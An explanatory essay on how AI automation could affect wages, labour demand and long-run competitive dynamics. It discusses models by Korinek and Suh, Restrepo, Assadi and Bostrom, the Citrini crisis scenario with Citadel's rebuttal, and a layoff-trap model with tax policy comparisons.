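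Other differences would remain. People own houses, land and shares, so some of the income from machines would go to them. They can vote and demand pensions, and as customers they may prefer to deal with other people. Property and political power could help people live well without a wage, but only customers' preference for dealing with people gives employers a reason to pay one.

AI is still some way from matching the whole range of what human workers can do. Kishtainy reports that the economist William Nordhaus designed tests for whether an economy is approaching unlimited growth without human workers, and found that most of the conditions were far from being met. Much of the economy involves physical work, so an AI system would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers to take over the economy completely. But capable robots could remove these obstacles.

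### Wages as machines approach full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what would happen to wages during the transition to AGI, which they define strictly as AI that can perform every task a human can. Their model divides all work into very small tasks and ranks these by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks. Human labour is still needed for the tasks too complex for machines, and people can also do the simpler ones.

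New work looks less reassuring when jobs are broken down into their parts. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine existing small tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, is the job of writing instructions for AI systems, and it consists of defining a goal, writing something down, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. If machines could do all the small tasks, they could do each new job as soon as somebody thought of it, and reinstatement would stop.

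In the model, tasks depend on one another. If machines do most of the work cheaply, the remaining human tasks become a bottleneck, and the people who do them can earn more. Automation therefore raises wages at first. But it also crowds workers into fewer and fewer tasks, and eventually there are too many workers for the tasks that are left. Labour keeps its scarcity value only while

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

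where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the limit is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations with this amount of capital, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, and then drop by about 85% before machines reach the limit. Someone who looked at wages when machines could do 80% of tasks would have seen nothing but gains.

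Investment can delay or prevent the fall in wages. More capital per worker raises the limit, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In Allen's account of industrial Britain, investment also ended the long stagnation of wages. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race between automation and investment.

| Scenario | Which tasks machines can do | What happens to wages |
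|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever reaching the end | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but never all of them | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

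A collapse in wages here means that a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital, since either can do the job. Wages do not fall to zero. In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat, so labour's share of income approaches zero. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which restates the four scenarios, adds that wages may fall even without full automation if automation moves fast enough.

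The scenarios illustrate assumptions and are not forecasts. Their results depend most on whether human work has a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh offer the brain's finite computing capacity as a reason to think it does. Two of their extensions have opposite effects. If AI automates research, technical progress can make wages grow again after the collapse. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, labour loses its scarcity value even under business as usual, after about 25 years in their example. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects in one model, so the net result is unknown.

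### What a person could earn beside a cheap machine

Suppose a machine writes 1,000 reports a day and costs $50 a day to run, or 5 cents per report. A person writes 10 equally good reports a day. Customers have no reason to pay more than 5 cents per report, so the person can earn at most 50 cents a day from writing reports.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, extends this reasoning to the whole economy. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work, including physical work, if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, such as producing energy and food, and the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of it grows too. Other work is supplementary, perhaps including hospitality, crafts and academic economics, and growth can continue without more of it. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside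 people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans. In either case the long-run wage has a ceiling:

wage ≤ value of a unit of computing power × computing power needed to replace the worker

The person who writes ten reports saves a hundredth of the machine's day, which is worth 50 cents.

Restrepo raises the possibility that most human work may escape automation because it is not important enough, though Fortune (2026) presented this as the paper's argument. The possibility is less comforting than it sounds, because in his model people keep doing supplementary work only because they do it so cheaply that replacing them would waste computing power.

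Since each wage has a ceiling while output grows with computing power, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo's figures suggest that computing power would have to grow a great deal for this to happen. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and the capacity of one brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains would have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all the world's computers. But a machine does not have to imitate a whole brain to write a report, so the figures for brains may greatly overstate the computing power needed to do a worker's job.

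A common reply to such fears is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that, instead of writing reports, the machine could check 1,000 contracts a day and the person only 2. If the person writes 10 reports, that frees a hundredth of the machine's day, enough to check 10 more contracts. It is therefore more efficient for the person to write reports than to check contracts, even though the machine is better at both. But checking those 10 contracts is worth only 50 cents, because anyone can rent a machine for a hundredth of a day at that price.

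Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that the pay will cover food and rent. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common comparison between AI trading with people and people trading with ants. Human time is valuable, so it might make sense to pay an ant for some small service. The horses were in the same position when their work was worth something, but less than their feed.

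The principle also does not guarantee that any essential job will be left to people. Restrepo explains that if only humans did one kind of bottleneck work, that work would hold back everything else as computing power grew, so AI would take it up too.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn more after AGI than before it. If they did not, they could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. The report writer could sell reports to a baker there and buy bread with the money. His result differs from Korinek and Suh's because the two models make different assumptions. Restrepo's workers begin with no computing power, and his basic model includes no other capital. Korinek and Suh's workers begin with plenty of capital, so their labour is scarce and well paid until the capital can do the work without them. A real zone without AI would need land, tools and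 energy, and would have to outbid the AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, although he expects AI to increase the supply of some of them. The argument also applies only to total wages, so particular workers could still lose heavily.

Scarce computing power would raise the ceiling on wages. If demand from drug companies pushed the price of the machine's time up to $20,000 a day, each report would cost $20, and the person could earn up to $200 a day. But that price would also give manufacturers a strong reason to build more machines. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns for a possibly long period, and then to become like other capital. A lasting shortage of energy or land could keep machines expensive, but people need energy and land too, so their higher pay might not buy them more.

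How suddenly wages change also depends on which resource is scarce. If it is computing power, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually, which gives workers time to move to other tasks. If it is software, a breakthrough could let firms automate a task all at once, and the wages of people with no other task to move to would drop immediately.

A preference for human service would remove the ceiling for some jobs, because customers who want a person do not see a machine as a substitute. Korinek and Suh call jobs "nostalgic" when society reserves them for humans although machines could do them. They suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough such jobs, wages keep growing in their model even when full automation is possible. Suppose that AI raises a country's income from 100 to 1,000, and that people spend a tenth of it on human services. Wages then total 100, compared with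 60 before, even though the labour share has fallen from 60% to 10%. If people spend only 2%, wages total 20.

Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers if machines became very good. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Korinek and Suh likewise suggest that it could become hard to justify keeping human judges if AI systems were clearly fairer. These examples are strong because patients and defendants care mainly about the result. Football fans, however, pay to watch people play, so a better robot team would not necessarily replace human players.

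## Can competition produce a world that almost nobody wants?

Customers who prefer human service can keep people in work, but an employer who prefers human staff may not be able to. A hotel owner who likes employing cleaners may have to replace them with robots if her rivals do so and cut their prices. Firms competing on cost have to match their rivals' low wages for the same reason.

The same reasoning applies to armies, churches and whole societies. If a practice gives an advantage to those who adopt it, those who refuse lose customers, territory or followers. Some then adopt it and the rest shrink or disappear, so the practice spreads regardless of what people want. Assadi asks in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* whether this process could decide the long-run course of the world. The result would be an evolutionary future, produced by competition, that almost no one would have chosen.

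The comparison is with what the most powerful actors would have chosen if they could have settled on a course before competing. A compromise among them counts as a chosen future, even if it fully satisfies none of them. So does a highly competitive world if people set up the competition on purpose, as they do with elections. Assadi's main historical example is farming, which spread even though it left many people less healthy.

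### Moloch and the fish farms

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) gives many everyday examples in *Meditations on Moloch*. Moloch is a monstrous figure of machinery, money and war in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Alexander uses the name for the incentives that keep a system going when everyone in it hates the result. He calls such a situation a multipolar trap. Competitors can get ahead by giving up something they value, and those who refuse fall behind. Once everyone has given it up, they have all lost something they valued and nobody is ahead any more.

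In one of his examples, 1,000 people each own a fish farm on the same lake, and each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Waste from any one farm lowers the earnings of every farm by $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone uses one, each owner earns $700. But an owner who then switches off his filter earns $999, because he saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, while everyone else drops to $699. Other owners do the same until all of them pollute and earn nothing.

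The trap depends on divided ownership. Someone who owned 400 of the farms would keep the filters on, since each filter would cost $300 a month and save those farms a total of $400. An enforced law requiring filters would also work.

Competition for survival can destroy art as well as profits. Alexander imagines rats on a fertile island who have time for art until their numbers reach the limit of the food supply. A group that gives up art to look for food then loses fewer members each generation than the others, and eventually no rat makes art.

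He names four things that have kept human societies from reaching that point: abundant resources, physical limits, coordination, and the need for businesses and politicians to please people. A coffee plantation will lose workers if it cuts wages too far and customers if it lets quality fall too far. New technology can weaken these restraints. Once robots can pick coffee more cheaply than people, the owner no longer has to keep workers satisfied.

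*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, is more optimistic that people can escape. Alexander had imagined a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses or objects. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it for fear of everyone else. The reply argues that someone would tell their family over dinner that the rule is absurd, the relatives would agree and not kill each other, and the idea would spread from friend to friend. People also usually deal with one another repeatedly, so those who cheat are trusted less later. Rivals can also stop competing, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did when they merged in 2000, after many PayPal employees had worked 100-hour weeks to beat X.com.

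These are good reasons to expect fewer traps than Alexander does, at least in small groups where people can see who cheats. They apply less to a thousand fish farmers, or to states that can hide their weapons. A merger ends the race between two firms only until another firm enters the market.

### Is present abundance an exception?

Rich societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi notes that nuclear power is generally safer and would spare them the costs of air pollution. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* observes that people in advanced economies have fewer than two children per couple, which is not what we would expect if they were competing to outbreed rivals.

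People in rich countries today have enough wealth to live long and happily even if they act on false beliefs or hold values that do not help them compete. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 essay, "This Is the Dream Time", that this freedom is temporary. Our distant ancestors lived in a more fragmented world than ours, with slower growth, incomes closer to subsistence and behaviour better adapted to survival, and he expects our distant descendants to live in a similar one. He returns to the argument in *Dreamtime Drift* (2024).

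Hanson points to small groups that already grow much faster than their neighbours, such as the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) puts their average at nine children per woman. If a group with 1% of the population doubled each generation while everyone else's numbers stayed the same, it would be a majority after seven generations. But this assumes the children stay. If couples in a sect had ten children each and eight of them left as adults, the sect would not grow.

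Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Economies have managed this for two centuries partly because people reproduce slowly and many couples want few children. Bostrom considers what would happen if minds could run on computers, as AI or as "uploads", detailed digital copies of human brains. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would need no childhood, so the population might double within days. No economy could keep up, and average income would fall until further copying became unaffordable. Settling other planets would not help for long, because even expansion at the speed of light adds resources much more slowly than unlimited copying adds minds.

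Competition also needs time to remove the alternatives. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic rivalry can push societies towards certain technologies regardless of their wishes. A state that refuses a superior weapon may lose a war, and a firm that refuses a cheaper process may lose its market. Where rivalry is weak, people can choose differently and survive. Assadi cites Dafoe when he grants that choice and imitation seem to matter more in the modern world than selection does. One explanation is that technology changes too fast for selection to finish. A practice that wins with one set of technologies may be useless with the next, before it has had time to displace its rivals, which is why generals are criticised for fighting the last war. If technology stopped changing, selection could have enough time to remove the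 alternatives.

This explains how costly practices can survive in rich societies, but it is hard to test, because Hanson can reply that selection has not yet had time to remove them. His forecast applies to a world of low incomes and slow innovation, and rich countries now have neither. AI could postpone that world, because faster invention would keep changing which practices win, or bring it closer, because minds that copy themselves would let the winners take over much sooner. Hanson now thinks he paid too little attention to how behaviour might change during the rich period, and to how painful a return to strong selection could be.

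### Mindless outsourcers and endless work

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that because evolution has produced consciousness, reason and civilisation, it will keep producing good things. That success may have been luck. We would see a record of success however rare it was, because planets where life failed early have no observers. Even if success was likely in the past, competition may favour different traits in future. He describes two ways this could go wrong, without predicting either.

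In the first scenario, the mindless outsourcers, uploads compete for work. Engineers learn to separate the parts of a mind, such as those for arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload can then rent a better arithmetic module instead of doing its own sums. Modules that follow a common standard spread because they can work with more partners. Soon uploads also rent modules to put their thoughts into words and make their personal decisions. More efficient rivals displace the uploads that still do everything themselves. In the end there may be no complete minds left, only modules that trade with one another. If none of these arrangements is conscious, the economy could be rich and ingenious with no one to enjoy it.

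This outcome depends on complete minds being inefficient, which may not be true. Bostrom concedes that a language module and an arithmetic module might work well together only if someone tailors them to each other. If so, something like a human mind could remain the best arrangement. A network of modules might also be conscious, though most people assume that today's corporations and states are not.

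In the "all work and no fun" scenario, workers are still conscious, but humour, love, games, art and friendship have become rare or disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete. The most profitable work might be dull, repetitive and intense, aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Evolution has not removed play and art, perhaps because they are useful as signals. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit bird can carry, and a joke or a poem may likewise display a quick mind. Bostrom doubts that this usefulness would protect them. Many displays serve to attract mates, and digital minds might not need mates to reproduce. Auditors who could inspect a mind directly might certify its abilities more efficiently, much as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on designer suits. Some signals are also simply waste, such as the potlatch ceremonies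 of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, where chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

Those who still care about enjoyment could lose their resources and die out, or they could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. Suppose they start out as rich as their more single-minded competitors, but their wealth grows by 2% a year while the competitors' grows by 4%. After a century, those who care about enjoyment are about seven times richer than before but own only about an eighth of the two groups' combined wealth.

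Bostrom would call even this a disaster, because the competitors would have used up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. By more ordinary standards it is a good outcome for those who survive, as long as they can keep what they own. He doubts they could keep it, since much stronger competitors might rob them or persuade governments to change the law in the competitors' favour.

However, enjoyment need not be a handicap if people can postpone it. Assadi cites an argument by Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano that a group could work and save as hard as any rival while the competition lasts, then pursue its own values once it is safe. A group that wants to fill the distant future with art and a group that wants to fill it with copies of itself would both begin by acquiring resources, so competition would not favour either. But the art lovers would have to stay patient while the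 danger lasted, perhaps for many generations, and still care about art at the end. They would also need to become safe at some point, or they could never stop competing.

### What could prevent an evolutionary future?

Bostrom suggests that a society could try to change which traits win by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives. A country that did this alone would produce less than its rivals and lose ground to them, so the competition would continue between countries. Its leaders might foresee this and drop the policy before any rival overtook them. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that people everywhere uphold.

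Assadi groups the ways to avoid an evolutionary future differently, into world government, strong coordination among many actors, and strong defensive advantage. He finds it hard to see how people could avoid that future without at least one of the three.

A world government would hold a monopoly on legitimate force and could ban practices that are profitable but harmful in the long run. Human organisation has grown from bands of foragers to states and a global economy, which suggests it might one day include everyone, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government could arise by agreement or by conquest. Assadi notes that industrialisation raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But several countries might accelerate together, and nuclear weapons can protect a poor country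 from a rich one.

*The Time of Perils* (2025) argues from several theories of international relations that humanity will probably unite under a world system of governance if it avoids extinction. The paper defines such a system to cover institutions, norms and structures, so it may include arrangements that Assadi would class as coordination. A world government would also have to last, whatever its form. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time Earth can support life.

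People can coordinate without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered fishing spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved one spot along every day, and they policed the system themselves. Rival states find coordination harder because they hide information and cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could divide the land 60 to 40 and avoid war, but the stronger country might then use its larger share to demand the rest.

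Technology might help states keep treaties. They could deposit money that they would forfeit by breaking a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But each side would have to trust the shared machine. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest but was not. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a nuclear weapon, which would let a country claim to have dismantled weapons it had kept. Some writers expect AGI systems to cooperate easily by showing one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because if these systems resemble today's machine-learning systems, they may find their code about as hard to read as we find our brains.

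A group with a strong enough defensive advantage could ignore its competitors. Foragers on the most isolated of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, could keep their way of life before ships could reach them, however many farmers lived on the mainland. Distance might one day offer similar protection in space, because the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence before then.

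### A lower bound, and the premise behind it

Assadi turns this argument into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He does not defend any particular numbers. As an illustration, suppose that the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their product is 0.21, so the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. It could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The figure also assumes that humanity survives and that uncontrolled AI does not seize power first. A 10% chance that either assumption fails would lower the minimum to about 19%.

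The result is sensitive to the inputs. With 95% confidence in a strong defensive advantage and the other two numbers unchanged, the bound is about 2%. Someone who gives each condition a 70% chance of appearing when the earlier ones are absent gets less than 3%, without being very confident about any one of them. But these probabilities are conditional, and the absence of one condition can make a later one less likely. If states distrust one another too much to form a world government, the same distrust will probably make other coordination harder.

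The argument depends mostly on a premise to which the formula assigns no probability, that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. If such a future is only 50% likely in that case, the illustrative bound halves to 10.5%. The premise could fail if competition is too weak to remove people who choose differently, or if technology changes too often for any practice to win permanently. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* adds that people, unlike biological evolution, can foresee problems and learn from each other. Assadi could protect the premise by counting strong social norms as a form of coordination, but that would make coordination more likely and so reduce the 0.6.

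### Could AGI let people choose their future?

Past societies could not have kept to one course permanently, even if they had agreed on it. Leaders died, their successors disagreed with them, and written instructions lost part of what their authors meant. Assadi suggests that AGI might change this. AGI systems need not age, and they could keep exact copies of complex goals, correct errors in them and return to an earlier version if the goals drifted. If such systems did most of the work and enforced the laws, a group of people could set the goals once, and those goals might then last indefinitely.

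This is a strong reason not to extrapolate from farming, since early farmers had no such means. But stable goals alone do not protect anyone from competition. If one country's AGI systems preserved its leisure and art while a rival's systems pursued only growth, the first country could still lose. Once a world government or a treaty existed, AGI would make it more durable. But the ability to copy software exactly could also speed up the evolution of digital minds, so the same technology that might help people choose their future might also prevent them from choosing it.

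A lasting choice could also be a bad one, and the "group of people" making it might be very small. Bostrom warns that blocking every unwanted change might require a static society that bans experimentation, which he considers undesirable in itself.

### Would an unchosen future be bad?

An evolutionary future is not bad by definition. Competition and selection shaped much of the present world, in which most people are richer and healthier than nearly all their ancestors. An evolutionary future is therefore a dystopia only if what wins the competition differs enough from what is good.

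Dafoe calls this danger "value erosion", the permanent loss of much of humanity's potential through competition. Assadi argues that success in competition and moral worth are different properties, so it would be strange if they always coincided. If the best possible future is vastly better than a merely good one, even a modest gap between competitive success and moral worth could count as an existential catastrophe. That conclusion depends on the demanding standard some philosophers apply to dystopia. By a more ordinary standard, a world is dystopian only if people live badly in it, as they would in a world of endless work. Assadi leaves open how likely that is.

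Prevention may also be hard. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop it will probably achieve little. The most obvious remedy, a world government strong enough to end an undesired dystopia, could create an enforced one. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable, partly because its rulers could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would reduce some risks while increasing the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression.

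Assadi thinks multilateral coordination may be more promising than world government. States that keep their independence can compare results and withdraw from an agreement that goes wrong, but they can also withdraw from one that is working well if breaking it would give them an advantage.

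## Could firms that replace workers with AI destroy the demand they depend on?

Each fish farmer in Alexander's example pollutes the lake because he saves the full cost of a filter and bears only a thousandth of the damage. An employer who replaces workers with AI may face a similar choice. The firm saves the workers' wages, while other firms lose most of the spending those wages supported. If enough employers do the same, they could all end up with lower costs but customers who can no longer afford their products.

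### The Citrini scenario

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026) describes a crisis in which firms replace workers with AI and destroy the demand they depend on, as if looking back from 30 June 2028. The investment research firm published the essay on 22 February 2026 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". The idea came from the investor Alap Shah.

In Citrini's scenario, AI becomes good enough to do much office work, and companies lay off staff. Profits rise at first, and companies spend part of the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue. These companies protect their margins by replacing more of their staff with AI, which restarts the loop. An ordinary recession eventually corrects its own cause. When builders have built too many houses, for example, they stop building, interest rates fall and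 construction recovers. Citrini's loop has "no natural brake" because AI keeps improving while sales fall.

The software company ServiceNow, which charges clients for each user, illustrates how layoffs spread. If its clients cut their workforces by 15%, they also cancel 15% of their licences. In the scenario, ServiceNow responds by laying off 15% of its own staff and putting the savings into AI.

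Falling sales do not stop companies from buying AI, because AI replaces a larger expense. Citrini imagines a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

Well-paid office workers have a disproportionate effect on demand. Citrini says the top 10% of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3–4%. In its scenario, a product manager earning $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. People like her compete with existing drivers and push down their pay. Savings sustain spending for two or three quarters before it drops.

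The crisis then reaches the financial system. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers will renew their subscriptions, and banks have issued mortgages, assuming that borrowers will keep their incomes. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Labour's share of national income has fallen to 46%, from 56% in 2024, and federal revenue is 12% below forecast because the government mostly taxes people's earnings.

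Investors took the essay seriously. The Dow Jones index fell by 821 points, IBM's shares lost nearly 13% and those of the delivery company DoorDash lost 6.6%, according to Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* calls the essay one catalyst of the sell-off. Fortune (2026) reports 85 million views for another essay, in which the AI executive Matt Shumer warned office workers about their jobs earlier that month.

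### The scenario's dates for October 2026

Citrini dated the events in its fictional history, so readers can compare the early ones with what happened. For October 2026, it described a stock market near its peak, with the S&P 500 close to 8,000 and the Nasdaq above 30,000, while employers were already advertising far fewer jobs. High share prices would fit an ordinary boom as well as the months before a crash, so the figures on job openings are a better test of the scenario.

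| US job openings in October 2026 | Citrini's scenario | Official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Below 5.5 million | 7.74 million |
| Change over the year | Down 15% | Up about 8% |
| Unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 | About 0.9 |

The number of openings was the highest since May 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026). Financial activities accounted for three-quarters of the October increase, and professional and business services had the biggest drop in layoffs. In the scenario, by contrast, openings collapse in software, finance and consulting in particular. The information sector, which includes software publishers, media and telecoms, fits the scenario better. Employers there laid off 2.7% of their workers in October, the highest rate on record apart from the start of the pandemic.

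Citrini's scenario attributes the crash of 2027 to a decline in hiring throughout 2026, and that decline did not happen. A crisis of this kind could still begin later than Citrini imagined. Rapid economic growth is less useful for judging the scenario, because Citrini had also assumed a boom at this stage. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September, helped by investment in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026).

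### Citadel Securities' reply

Two days after the essay, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), which begins with data from the time. Unemployment was 4.28%, and employers were advertising 11% more jobs for software engineers than a year earlier. The share of working-age adults who used generative AI every day for work was roughly stable, whereas Flight would expect it to be climbing if mass replacement were near. These figures are evidence against a crisis having already begun, but they are weak evidence about 2028, since Citrini also placed the serious damage later.

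Flight then distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast firms adopt it. Even if AI systems help to build better ones, a company still has to reorganise its work, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes. He expects adoption to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the remaining uses become less profitable.

Computing power is another limit. To replace office workers on a large scale, firms would need vastly more of it than they use now, and they would bid up its price. They would keep workers for any task where computing cost more than labor. This would be a natural brake of the kind that Citrini says is missing, though it may be temporary, since Korinek and Suh expect the shortage to end eventually.

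Flight's main economic objection is that measured output cannot rise while total demand collapses. When AI makes production cheaper, firms can lower their prices, which lets customers buy more, or keep higher profits, which they can invest. National accounts also treat all output as bought by someone, whether as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. The objection is sound against what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the accounts but never circulates through the economy. A recession is still possible, because firms that expect fewer sales can produce less. In Citrini's own story, real output falls in 2027.

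Flight grants that labour's share of income could collapse if AI can replace nearly all workers at a stable cost. Even then, he argues, owners would spend some of their profits, invest some and pay some in tax, and a democratic government would probably redistribute income before the worst happened. Citrini's characters propose such policies, including payments to displaced workers funded partly by a tax on AI computing, but politicians argue about them for too long. The disagreement is partly about how fast governments act. During the pandemic, as Citrini notes, the American government readily accepted deficits of 15%, but everyone understood that emergency to be temporary.

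Lastly, Flight expects AI to help workers more often than it replaces them, as Microsoft Office did, and he notes that Keynes underestimated how much more people would want to buy. Both comparisons apply only if the additional goods and services will need human labour. Citrini's essay argues that they won't, because AI also improves at the tasks people would move to.

Flight concludes that a lasting fall in demand would require much faster AI adoption, almost complete replacement of workers, no government response, very little new investment and unlimited computing power. A severe but temporary recession seems to require less, since a fast wave of layoffs and a slow government response could cause one.

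A less dramatic possibility is that demand holds up and workers still gain little. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky compared the situation to the Engels' pause. That period in Britain shows that weak wages do not have to bring production down. In February 2026, analysts at the Bank of America Institute observed that recent productivity gains had gone mainly to profits, while labour's share of national income had fallen.

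### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model of competition between identical firms to explain why firms would keep laying off workers even when they can all see that layoffs will shrink their market. Each firm starts with the same number of tasks, all done by people, and chooses what fraction of them to give to AI.

Suppose that a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3. The firm then saves

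s = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

on each task it automates. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits, and so loses 0.7. Workers spend half of their income on the products of this sector, so the sector loses sales of

l = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

for each automated task. Because the firms are identical and sell at the same price, they divide total sales equally. With five firms, each bears only a fifth of this loss, or 0.07, and its four rivals bear the remaining 0.28.

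Automation also becomes harder as it proceeds. Firms begin with the tasks that are easiest to hand over, and the cost of fitting AI into the next task rises in proportion to the fraction already automated (α). The constant k measures this friction, which is 1 here. A firm goes on automating until the saving on the next task equals the friction plus its own share of the lost sales:

s = kα + l/N

where N is the number of firms. Each firm therefore automates

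α = (s − l/N) / k = 0.7 − 0.07 = 0.63

or 63% of its tasks. If the five firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

α = (s − l) / k = 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35

They would automate 35%. This is the level that gives the firms the highest total profit, without any weight on what happens to workers.

To see why the firms do not stop there, suppose that each has 100 tasks and made a profit of 10 before AI arrived.

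| One firm's profit | The other four automate 35% | The other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| It automates 35% | 16.1 | 8.3 |
| It automates 63% | 20.0 | 12.2 |

Whatever the others do, the firm earns 3.9 more by automating 63% than by stopping at 35%. All five firms therefore automate 63% and earn 12.2, although they would have earned 16.1 if they had all stopped at 35%. Workers also lose, as the combined income of each firm's present and former workers falls from 100 to 56, compared with 76 if the firms had stopped at 35%. Better forecasts would not help, because every firm in the model already knows these outcomes. Promises to hold back would not help either, because a firm gains by breaking its promise even if the others keep theirs.

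In this example the firms still earn more than they did before AI. They would earn less than before if AI saved less per task than the sector lost in sales. Suppose AI costs 0.7 rather than 0.3, so the saving is 0.3, and there is no friction. Each firm still gains from automating, since its own share of the lost sales is 0.07. All five automate everything, and each firm's profit falls from 10 to 5.

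Competition makes the problem worse in the model. A firm with no rivals would bear the whole loss of sales and automate 35%. Two firms would automate 52.5% each, and with a very large number of firms the share would approach 70%, twice the joint optimum. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect automation to be most excessive in industries with many small competitors, rather than in those with one dominant company.

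Better AI does not solve the problem either. If AI produces more per task than a person, a firm that automates further than its rivals can take some of their customers. Since every firm tries this, they all automate more and none gains market share. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place.

### Why tax automation instead of paying a basic income?

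The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that people who harm others should pay a tax equal to the harm. In the example, each automated task costs the other four firms 0.28 in sales, so the tax would be 0.28 per task. A firm would then find it profitable to automate only 35% of its tasks.

A basic income, by contrast, pays everyone the same amount whether or not they have lost a job. People would buy more, so every firm's profit would rise. But it would rise by the same amount in all four cells of the table, so the firm would still earn 3.9 more by automating 63%. A tax on profits also fails, because if the government takes a quarter of whatever a firm earns, the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it.

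The formulas in the paper allow a comparison of several policies for the same five firms.

| Policy | Tasks each firm automates | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Basic income or profit tax | 63% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 58% | 35% |
| Four of the five firms act as one | 42% for the four, 63% for the fifth | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of lost wages instead of 30% | 66% | 50% |
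| Tax of 0.28 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

Profit-sharing helps a little because workers spend some of the profits in the sector, but most of that spending goes to rival firms. Retraining displaced workers or insuring them against lost wages leads firms to automate slightly more, but the harm per task falls by much more. As a result, the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly shrinks from 28 percentage points to 16.

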